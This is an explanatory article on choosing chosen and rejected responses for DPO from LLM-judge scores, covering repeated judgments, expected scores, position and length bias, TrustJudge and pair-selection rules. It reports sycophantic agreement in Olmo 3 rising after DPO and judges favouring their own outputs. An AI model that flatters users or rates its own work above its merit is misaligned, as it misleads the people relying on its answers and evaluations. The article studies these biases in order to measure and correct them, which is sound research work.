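# Choosing preferred and rejected responses from judge scores: selection rules, label noise and self-preference bias

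## Judges, judgments and preference pairs

Preference training improves a language model with pairs of outputs, one marked better and one marked worse. It is one of three methods that developers usually combine once a model has learned to continue text, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data. The three are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given outputs; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on these pairs; and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for single outputs as it produces them.

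The better output in a pair is the *chosen* one, the worse is the *rejected* one, and the model trained on the pairs is the *policy*. Human raters are slow and expensive, so another language model often judges the outputs instead. For Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, developers collected answers to 271,000 prompts from several strong models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the scoring cost about $10,000. The institute's later Olmo 3 still uses 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Another 125,000 pairs were made without a judge, by taking a large model's answer as the chosen one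 and a much smaller model's answer as the rejected one.

### What a judge produces

A *judge* is any model that scores or compares outputs. Some judges are reward models, which return only a number. Others are language models, which write a *judgment*, a text that usually gives some reasoning (the rationale) and then a score or verdict. A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same judge can give the same answer different scores in two judgments.

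*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models as judges. In it, GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. *Pairwise* judging compares two outputs and picks the better one, while *pointwise* judging scores each output alone. The number of comparisons grows quickly if every pair is judged, from six for four answers to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise judging needs only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences, and its scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.

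A judge is more accurate when its prompt includes a correct answer. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. Most prompts don't come with a *gold label*, which is a verdict, score or answer that researchers treat as correct because it comes from humans, an answer key or a trusted stronger judge.

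### Why training uses pairs

One way to use a judge's scores is to fine-tune a model on the highest-scoring answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this didn't help, but that training on preference pairs from the same kind of self-scored data did. After SFT on 11,254 answers that the model had scored 5 out of 5, it won 29% of comparisons against the baseline and lost 30%.

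Geng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on answers containing a controlled number of bold section headings. The untrained model wrote 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from training a model to imitate them. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1. The model had therefore learned from the difference within each pair to write more headings, and it wrote far more than either example contained. The same holds for quality in general, though the effect is much smaller. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on pairs from weaker models lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1 with SFT and raised it to 64.5 with DPO.

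The policy learns whatever separates the two outputs, including unintended differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, roughly its tendency to go along with the user, more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs raised the rate less than training only on the pairs that prefer a large model's output to a small model's.

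### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method. For each training pair there is a loss, and training lowers its average over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big),\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen output ("winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one ("loser").
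- $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for output $y$. It is positive where the policy gives $y$ the higher probability and negative where it gives the lower.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives to output $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, usually the SFT model.
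- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training ties the policy to the reference. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.

The formula comes from an older two-stage procedure. There, developers fit a reward model to preferences and then train the policy to earn high reward without straying far from the reference. The reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry assumption, that the probability of one output beating another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy for a given reward $r$ satisfies

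$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. In a difference between two outputs for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains, $\beta$ times the log of the probability ratio, works as an implicit reward, and no separate reward model is necessary.

One gradient step on a pair pushes the chosen output's probability up and the rejected output's down. The push is weighted by $\sigma$ of the rejected output's implicit reward minus the chosen output's, so it is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. At the start, policy and reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. Suppose that after some training the chosen output's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected output's has fallen by 3. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap between implicit rewards is 0.5, the loss has dropped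 from 0.69 to 0.47, and the weight has dropped to 0.38. If the rejected output had the higher implicit reward instead, the weight would be above 0.5.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs. If the chosen output's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 6, the loss is the same as if the chosen one's had risen by 5 and the rejected one's had not changed. Chosen outputs do lose probability in practice. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one step on an isolated pair has the intended effect, but that related answers in a larger data set complicate the picture. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in chosen outputs' probability likelihood displacement and traces it to pairs whose two members are too alike in the model's internal representation.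 Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes", and training Llama-3-8B to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The fall may also persist as training continues. In one four-epoch run reported in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in every later one.

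The judge's scores do not appear in the loss. The *score margin* of a pair is the judge's score for the chosen output minus its score for the rejected one. A pair with a margin of a quarter of a point enters the loss in exactly the same way as a pair with a margin of four points, so the scores affect the policy only through the selection of pairs.

### Two selection problems

Suppose we sample four outputs, called *candidates*, for the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" A judge scores each candidate four times on a scale from 0 to 5.

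| Response | Content | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Water expands as it freezes, because its molecules lock into an open lattice, so ice is less dense | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.5 |
| B | Ice is less dense than water; no reason given | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 |
| C | The right answer, buried in paragraphs about icebergs | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3.25 |
| D | Ice floats because it is cold | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2.0 |

**Picking responses.** To train the policy that answers questions, a developer pairs two of these four responses and treats the one with the higher score as preferred. There are six possible pairs, with margins that range from 0.5 for A over B to 2.5 for A over D. The selection rule determines which pair or pairs to use for training, and whether to drop the prompt if the scores are too close.

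**Picking judgments.** Now suppose the developer wants to train a better judge. The preference pair then comes from the four judgments of response B, which gave scores of 3, 4, 4 and 5, rather than from the four responses. The loss is the same, but the policy is now the judge. The prompt $x$ consists of the judge's instructions, the question and response B, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two of the four judgments, including their rationales.

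Judgments can't be ranked by the scores they give, because a judgment that gives a 5 isn't necessarily more accurate than one that gives a 3. Some other signal is needed to identify the right judgment. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists three that researchers have used: a gold label; a *majority vote*, which treats the most frequent score among the repeated samples as correct; and a *meta-judge*, a model that judges judgments rather than responses.

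The signals can conflict. If a human expert has given response B a 5, the judgment with the 5 is chosen and any of the others can be rejected. Under a majority vote, the right score is 4, so the judgment with the 5 becomes a candidate for rejection. Neither signal separates the two judgments that gave a 4, although one may have taken off a point for the missing reason and the other for something irrelevant.

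### The Self-Rewarding loop

Both problems were already present in Yuan and colleagues' loop, although their method trained on pairs only for the first. One model, Llama 2 70B, wrote answers, scored them and then trained on those scores.

Training began with SFT on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To produce the judging examples, an earlier version of the model judged answers that humans had already ranked, and the researchers kept the judgments whose scores agreed with the human ranking. The human ranking therefore served as a gold label for selecting judgments, and the model was trained to imitate the selected ones rather than on preference pairs.

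The judge's instructions contained a five-point additive rubric. An answer earned one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering its basic elements. It earned a fourth for being clear, well organised and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for being expert, tailored to the user and free of anything superfluous. The judge wrote a short justification and then the total. Before any judge training, the model ordered pairs of answers as humans did 65.1% of the time with this rubric, compared with 26.6% with an older prompt that described the five grades as alternatives to choose from.

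Each round then ran as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model sampled four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model judged every answer three times, and the average became the score.
4. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If the two scores were equal, the pair dropped out.
5. DPO on these pairs produced the next model.

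The first DPO round used 3,964 pairs and the next 6,942. The main results, where M1 is the model after SFT and M2 and M3 are the models after one and two rounds of DPO:

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judge's agreement with human ordering of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

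AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade two-turn conversations. In direct comparisons, M2 beat M1 in 55.5% of cases and lost in 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 in 47.7% and lost in 12.5%.

It is hard to say how much of this is real improvement, because answers more than doubled in length (last row of the table) and judges tend to score long answers higher. The AlpacaEval figures are raw win rates. A *length-controlled win rate*, which adjusts statistically for answer length, would have been more informative. The researchers named length as a possible factor. A blind comparison on 50 prompts agreed with GPT-4 about the direction of progress, but the researchers did the rating themselves. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small.

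The judge's improvement is the more surprising result, since the loop added no judging examples after the start. The researchers guessed that a model which follows instructions better also follows judging instructions better. The loop could run without the initial judging examples, but they helped a good deal. Without them, some judgments broke the required format, the scores mostly converged to 4, and the first DPO round had only 541 pairs. The models trained this way still improved on the SFT baseline in each round, but they lagged far behind those that started with judging examples.

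Later work changed different parts of the loop. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added pairs of judgments. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model judge individual reasoning steps, because existing methods did poorly in mathematics. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, replaced the written score with the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer.

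### What the selector can get wrong

When the worse response in a pair is labeled as preferred, DPO trains the policy to make that response more likely relative to the better one. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs mislabeled in this way.

Some of the faults are due to chance. In the ice example, A averages half a point more than B. But if the judge had scored each response only once, drawing at random from the scores in the table, B would have come out ahead one time in eight and the two would have tied three times in eight. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this instability by having two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers fifty times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. (Yagubyan calls this share a flip rate too, but it measures how inconsistent a judge is rather than how often it is wrong.) The rate varied widely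 across questions, from zero for about a third of them to 56% for one. Both answers in each pair were good, which makes this a hard test. Verdicts on a pair like A and D would be much steadier.

Repeating the judgment and averaging the results reduces random error but not systematic error, which points the same way every time. Zheng and colleagues padded answers by rewording the items of a list and repeating them. Two of three judges preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, even GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Order still affects newer judges, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites a benchmark on which eight of nine ended up always picking the first answer. Systematic error is probably more dangerous for training than random error, because it creates a consistent difference within the preference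 pairs, which DPO then amplifies. The increasingly long answers in the Self-Rewarding loop fit this pattern.

A judge may also show *self-preference bias*, the tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve their high scores. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They considered their data too limited to establish whether the bias existed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) has since found that judges of text and images tended to favour their own outputs. Using a more capable judge may not reduce the bias, since *Judging the Judges* cites a 2026 measurement in which the bias did not correlate strongly with the judge's capability.

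The effect of self-preference bias depends on where the candidates come from. In a *mixed-source pool*, with candidates from several models, a judge may score its own response above a better one from another model. In a *same-source pool*, all the candidates come from one model, as in the Self-Rewarding loop, and a bonus added equally to all four doesn't change their ranking. Self-preference would still distort the choice if some of the four were more typical of the model's style than others.

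## Turning repeated judgments into a score

To rank the ice answers, a developer needs a single score for each, but four judgments of answer B gave 3, 4, 4 and 5. The usual solution is to average them, which gives B a score of 4. The number of judgments needed depends on how large the judge's random error is compared with the differences in quality it has to detect.

Yagubyan's two judges also scored each answer separately, fifty times, on a ten-point scale. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points on average with one judge and 0.36 with the other, so a single 9 against a single 8 is weak evidence of a real difference. Random variation made up 45% of the total variance in scores. The other 55% came from differences between questions, which don't help rank two answers to the same question.

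### Averaging and bias

Suppose one response is better than another by 0.3 points, and each judgment adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging $n$ judgments reduces the standard deviation of the error to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of ranking the two responses wrongly is

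$$P(\text{wrong})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.3-b}{\sqrt{2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $b$ is any bias towards the worse response. Take $b=0$ first. With one judgment each, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.41, nearly five times the real gap, and the judge ranks the pair wrongly 42% of the time. With eleven judgments each it is 0.43, and the error rate falls to 24%.

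Suppose the judge also gives the worse response 0.4 points too many in every judgment, perhaps because that response is longer. The worse response then scores 0.1 points higher on average. The error rate rises from 53% with one judgment to 59% with eleven, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias.

| Judgments per response | Wrong ranking, no bias | Wrong ranking, bias of 0.4 |
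|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 53% |
| 3 | 36% | 55% |
| 11 | 24% | 59% |
| 100 | 2% | 76% |

A bias smaller than the real gap does less damage. With a bias of 0.2, eleven judgments still reduce the error rate, but only from 47% to 41%.

In the column without bias, the error rate keeps falling towards zero, but real judges stop improving much earlier. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* averaged eleven judgments per response. With seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts, that comes to about 385,000 judgments per training round. The researchers chose eleven after early experiments in which more judgments gave a similar or worse correlation with human ratings.

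Two other judges levelled off in much the same range. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) tested DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own criteria for each question before scoring the responses. Its average accuracy over several benchmarks was 67.9% with one sample, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge for reasoning tasks and tested it on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs that each contain a right and a wrong answer to a hard question. Its accuracy was 56.9% with one judgment, 64.1% with a majority vote over nine, and 64.9% over 30. Bias would explain this levelling off, although none of these experiments measured how much of the remaining error was systematic.

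Yagubyan's results, which measure consistency rather than accuracy, look more favourable to repetition. A single comparison matched the judge's own majority verdict over fifty runs 86.6% of the time, and a majority vote over eleven runs matched it 95% of the time. Harder questions needed more runs, with the less stable half of the questions taking fifteen to reach a 90% match.

Developers can also reduce the randomness by lowering the judge's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples. At temperature 0, the share of verdicts in Yagubyan's tests that differed from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Lowering the temperature makes a judge more repeatable but does not change its bias. Some of that bias comes from the prompt. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority winner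 changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Using several different judges averages out the biases that differ between them, but not the ones they share. Language models often learn from overlapping data and develop similar style preferences, so a shared bias can lead a panel to agree on the wrong judgment. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) examined panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks and found that the majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items.

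Ba and colleagues therefore tried to predict which verdicts were unreliable without using correct answers. Their risk score rises when the panel is divided, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers would predict, and when changes such as swapping the order of the two answers alter the verdict. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the panel was wrong on 34% of all items but only 20% of the lower-risk half. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 23% and 6%. They did not test the score on training data, but it might work well there, since a developer can usually discard half the prompts.

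### Unusable judgments and ties

A judge gives its score in written text, so a program has to extract it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did this with simple text patterns, discarded every judgment with no readable score or a score outside the scale, and averaged the remaining scores.

Discarding failed judgments is harmless if the failures are unrelated to the response, but they aren't always unrelated. A judge that reasons at length may reach its output limit before it gives a score, probably more often when the responses are long or difficult. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges and switched off the built-in reasoning of seven, partly to stop the reasoning from cutting off the verdict. Format problems can also make a judge look worse than it is. Two of Xu and colleagues' comparison judges had systematic trouble with the output format, and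 one scored only 16% on JudgeBench. When training their own judge, Xu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for the right verdict, and separately added 0.5 for a correctly formatted judgment or subtracted 0.5 for any other.

When some programs can't parse a judgment, they substitute a default, such as a tie or a middling score, and average it in as if the judge had given it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts parsing failures and these defaults as part of a judge's reliability, alongside its accuracy and bias.

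A whole-number scale from 0 to 5 has only six values, so two responses of similar quality often get the same score. The average of eleven such scores can take 56 values, which makes exact ties much rarer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* found that its five-point rubric often produced ties and that averaging was needed to separate responses. Ties became more common during training as more responses scored close to the maximum. The judge was instructed to give whole numbers but also began to give scores such as 4.5 and 4.75. These fractional scores helped to distinguish good responses from slightly better ones.

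Breaking a tie doesn't necessarily produce a meaningful ranking. Two averages may differ by 0.09 only because one of eleven judgments was a point higher, which is well within the random error.

### The expected score

Sampling many scores is an indirect way to estimate a distribution that the judge has already computed. When the judge is about to write its score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If $p(k)$ is the probability of the token for score $k$, the expected score is

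$$\bar{s}=\frac{\sum_k k\,p(k)}{\sum_k p(k)}.$$

The denominator corrects for probability the judge gives to tokens that aren't scores. Without it, a judge that puts 90% on a 4 and 10% on some other word would appear to give a 3.6.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a judge grading a travel post assigns a probability of 62% to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. The most likely score is 3, and the expected score is 3.38. Another post with 95% on a 3 and 5% on a 4 would have the same most likely score but an expected score of 3.05.

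Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the expected score with the most likely score for four judges on pairs where the better response was known. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Almost all of the advantage came from pairs where the most likely scores tied, and on the other pairs the two methods were about equally accurate. With GPT-4o scoring responses from 1 to 9, the most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set for judges, and the expected score picked the better response in 72% of those ties. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the expected score was right on 69% of them.

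Using a finer scale does not remove the need to take the expected score. When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more often than before, and the accuracy of its expected score fell from 88.0% to 86.7%.

Reasoning before scoring can make the expected score less useful, because most of the probability falls on one score once the judge has written a rationale. Without a rationale, the spread of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was more than twice as wide. Dropping the rationale raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's expected score from 72.7% to 79.3%, but the accuracy of its most likely score rose only from 69.6% to 72.2%. The experiment used one rationale per judgment, so it doesn't settle whether a judge should reason. Sampling several rationales would restore some of the lost variety. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist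 Reward Modeling* tested a version of this, combining several samples with token probabilities, on a more conventional judge trained as far as possible on the same data as DeepSeek-GRM. Eight samples raised the judge's accuracy by 0.6 points with plain voting and by 1.1 points when token probabilities weighted the votes.

The method also needs access to the probabilities. Most providers in the comparison by Norman and colleagues didn't expose them, so users of those models have to sample several scores and average them.

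### Asking in both orders

Pairwise judging is more accurate than pointwise scoring for some judges and less accurate for others. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi on RewardBench, GPT-4o was more accurate with pairwise judging (90.5% versus 88.0%), while Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with pointwise scoring (79.3% versus 74.2%).

Comparing two responses also introduces a bias that pointwise scoring doesn't have, because one response has to come first and the judge may favor a position. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and measured how far each judge was from choosing each position 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, which means Qwen 3 8B chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same items again,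 so a developer who checked only repeatability would have picked a judge with a large position bias.

The order of the responses matters more when the question is hard. For the median judge in the study, swapping the responses changed the verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench and 17% of pairs from the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 8% to 25%. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven judges and interpreted it as guessing, where a judge that can't tell which answer is right chooses by position. The strongest models may be exceptions, as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

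Unlike most biases, position bias is easy to reverse. If a judge favours the first response by a fixed amount, asking once in each order gives both responses the same advantage. Deciding what to do when the two verdicts disagree is harder, and many pipelines record a tie.

Suppose a judge sees response A first and gives A a 90% chance of being better. With B first, it gives A only 40%. The two verdicts contradict each other, but the probabilities add up to 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so A wins. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that adding the probabilities before deciding raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. The judge could also declare a tie, which earned half a point, so a judge that declared nearly everything a tie would score close to 56.7%. The gain therefore means that contradictory verdicts still contain useful information about which response is better. However,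 calibration worsened, with mean squared error rising from 0.240 to 0.265, because the judge now gave firm verdicts on doubtful pairs. In preference training, a doubtful pair counts as much as a clear one, so a developer with plenty of prompts might prefer to drop the contradictory pairs.

Training can make the judge itself less sensitive to order. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in which the judge wrote 32 judgments of each pair, 16 in each order. They compared each judgment's reward with both the average of all 32 and the average for its own order. The share of JudgeBench pairs on which the judge chose the same response in both orders rose from 68.9% to 81.1%, and the share it judged correctly in both orders rose from 49.1% to 56.9%. Putting both orders into the training data as separate examples took twice as long and reached 77.7% and 51.7%.

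### TrustJudge

A judge's comparisons can contradict its scores or each other. Wang, Song and colleagues measured both problems and proposed a set of remedies called TrustJudge.

*Score-comparison inconsistency* occurs when the higher-scored of two responses doesn't win their direct comparison, or when two responses with equal scores don't tie. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs where this happens.

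*Pairwise transitivity inconsistency* occurs among three or more responses. The judge may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, which can form a cycle. Or it may rate A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. The researchers reported the share of all sets of four or five responses that contained at least one such violation.

For scores, TrustJudge has the judge grade on a 100-point scale, takes the expected score and converts it back to the original scale. The formula as printed exponentiates the probabilities, which would pull every score towards the middle of the scale, so reimplementations should use log-probabilities instead. For comparisons, TrustJudge runs the judge in both orders and adds the probabilities, as in the example above. An alternative version keeps the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, meaning the one whose text the model predicts better.

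The researchers tested this on answers to 580 questions from two benchmarks. The baselines were a plain five-point score and, for comparisons, a rule that recorded a tie whenever the two orders disagreed. They also tested scoring in the style of G-Eval, an earlier method that uses token probabilities without normalising them.

| Judge | Conflict ratio: plain score | G-Eval style | TrustJudge | Sets of five with a violation: baseline | TrustJudge |
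|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

G-Eval-style scoring, the older method, accounts for most of the reduction in score conflicts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it removes 7.5 points of conflict, and TrustJudge removes another 0.9.

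The drop in transitivity violations is larger, but it overstates the gain in accuracy. Most of the baseline's violations involved ties, and a method that rarely declares a tie will have few such violations even if its verdicts are wrong. Some of these violations aren't mistakes. If A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, a judge can reasonably call both pairs ties and still prefer A to C. Agreement with human-checked verdicts is a better test, and it rose by much less, from 80.4% to 81.6% for the 70B Llama and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest one.

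Wang, Song and colleagues also used the scores to select DPO pairs. They fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 examples, collected answers to 5,000 questions from a variety of models, and trained one version of each model on pairs selected with five-point scores and another on pairs selected with TrustJudge scores. The AlpacaEval 2 results, with the *length-controlled win rate* first and the raw win rate second:

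| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 11.2% / 8.0% | 11.9% / 8.1% |
| DPO, five-point scores | 19.1% / 20.9% | 16.8% / 15.1% |
| DPO, TrustJudge scores | 20.5% / 24.2% | 18.5% / 18.8% |

The improvements of 16.21 and 10.69 points that the paper's text reports over the five-point baseline are actually gains in raw win rate over the SFT models. Over the five-point baseline, the raw win rate rose by 3.2 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen, and the length-controlled win rate rose by 1.4 and 1.7. With 805 test questions, each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 1.4 points, so the length-controlled gains could be due to chance. Adjusting for length removes more than half of the raw gain, so the new scores may partly have selected longer answers. The experiment changed the scale and the scoring method together, so it can't show which of them helped.

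## Picking a pair of responses from the scores

Once every response has a score, the developer needs a rule that turns the scores into a chosen and a rejected response. Eight responses allow 28 pairs, and the published rules disagree about which of them to train on. Suppose a policy answers "Why does ice float on water?" eight times and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 9, averaged over several judgments:

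| Response | Content | Score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The right reason in a few sentences | 6.0 | 90 |
| R2 | The full reason, with the crystal lattice | 8.5 | 180 |
| R3 | Rambling, and wrong about trapped air | 4.2 | 300 |
| R4 | The right reason, no example | 7.0 | 150 |
| R5 | Almost the same text as R4, but with one fact wrong | 5.5 | 150 |
| R6 | The full reason, plus asides on icebergs and ponds | 8.8 | 420 |
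| R7 | Ice floats because it is cold | 1.5 | 40 |
| R8 | The right reason, repeated several times | 6.5 | 240 |

In the next table, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $m$ is the mean of the eight scores (6.0) and $d$ is their standard deviation (2.2).

| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | largest $s_w$, smallest $s_l$ | R6 over R7 |
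| Minimum margin | $s_w-s_l\ge 4$ | eight pairs, all with R7 or R3 rejected |
| Moderate margin | $2\le s_w-s_l\le 3$ | eight pairs, including R3 over R7 |
| Moderate margin and a floor | the same, and $s_w\ge 8$ | R6 over R8 or R1; R2 over R8, R1 or R5 |
| Fixed positions, two deviations | scores nearest to $m+2d$ and $m-2d$ | R6 over R7 |
| Fixed positions, one deviation | scores nearest to $m+d$ and $m-d$ | R2 over R3 |
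| Highest of all against lowest of five | smallest $s_l$ among R1 to R5 only | R6 over R3 |
| Reward gap relative to distance (DCRM) | best ratio | R4 over R5 |
| Several pairs per prompt | four widest margins, no response used more than twice | R6 and R2, each over R7 and R3 |
| Length rule, narrow bands | shortest near the top, longest near the bottom | R2 over R7 |
| Length rule, wide bands | the same | R1 over R3 |

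Most of the rules choose R6 or R2. They differ more about the rejected response, which can be R7, R3, R5, R1 or R8.

### Highest against lowest

Yuan and colleagues' loop used this rule with four candidates, and it is still the usual one. It needs no threshold and gives the widest score margin of any pair. One objection is that it overrates the top candidate. A response can rank first because it is good or because the judge's errors raised its score, and the top response of eight usually ranks first partly for both reasons.

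Let $q$ be a response's true quality and $s$ its score, both measured from the average. If quality and the judge's error follow normal distributions with variances $v_q$ and $v_e$, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$E[q\mid s]=\frac{v_q}{v_q+v_e}\,s.$$

When quality and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Scores include both quality and error, so their standard deviation is 1.41 times that of quality alone, and the top score is on average 2.0 standard deviations of quality above the mean. The true quality of that response is on average only 1.0 above the mean. The score of the lowest-scoring response understates its quality by the same amount on average.

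This alone doesn't make pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest a bad rule. Every score shrinks by the same fraction, so the response with the highest score still has the highest expected quality. The true gap between the two responses is 2.0 standard deviations on average, rather than the apparent 4.0, but the judge still orders them wrongly only about 4% of the time, compared with 25% for two responses picked at random.

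The argument depends on large judge errors being sufficiently rare. Suppose the judge measures quality exactly, except that one response in a hundred contains something that wrongly raises its score by five standard deviations. The chance of having at least one such response is 8% with eight candidates and 87% with 200, and in the larger set it then nearly always gets the top score. The true quality of the top-scored candidate averages 1.3 standard deviations above the mean with eight candidates, but only about 0.8 with 200. Sampling more candidates can therefore make the chosen response worse when errors are heavy-tailed like these.

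Bias in the scores can carry over to the policy. Suppose a score is the sum of quality, a bonus for length and random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The top response of eight then scores about 2.5 above average, on average, with each part contributing about 0.8. The random error averages out over many pairs, but the length bonus doesn't, so the policy learns to write longer responses.

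### Sampling more candidates

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one for increasing numbers of candidates. They trained four models, two based on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B, with prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. They scored the candidates with a reward model, ArmoRM. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 was 23.8% before training. Training raised it to 45.2% with five candidates per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but only to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

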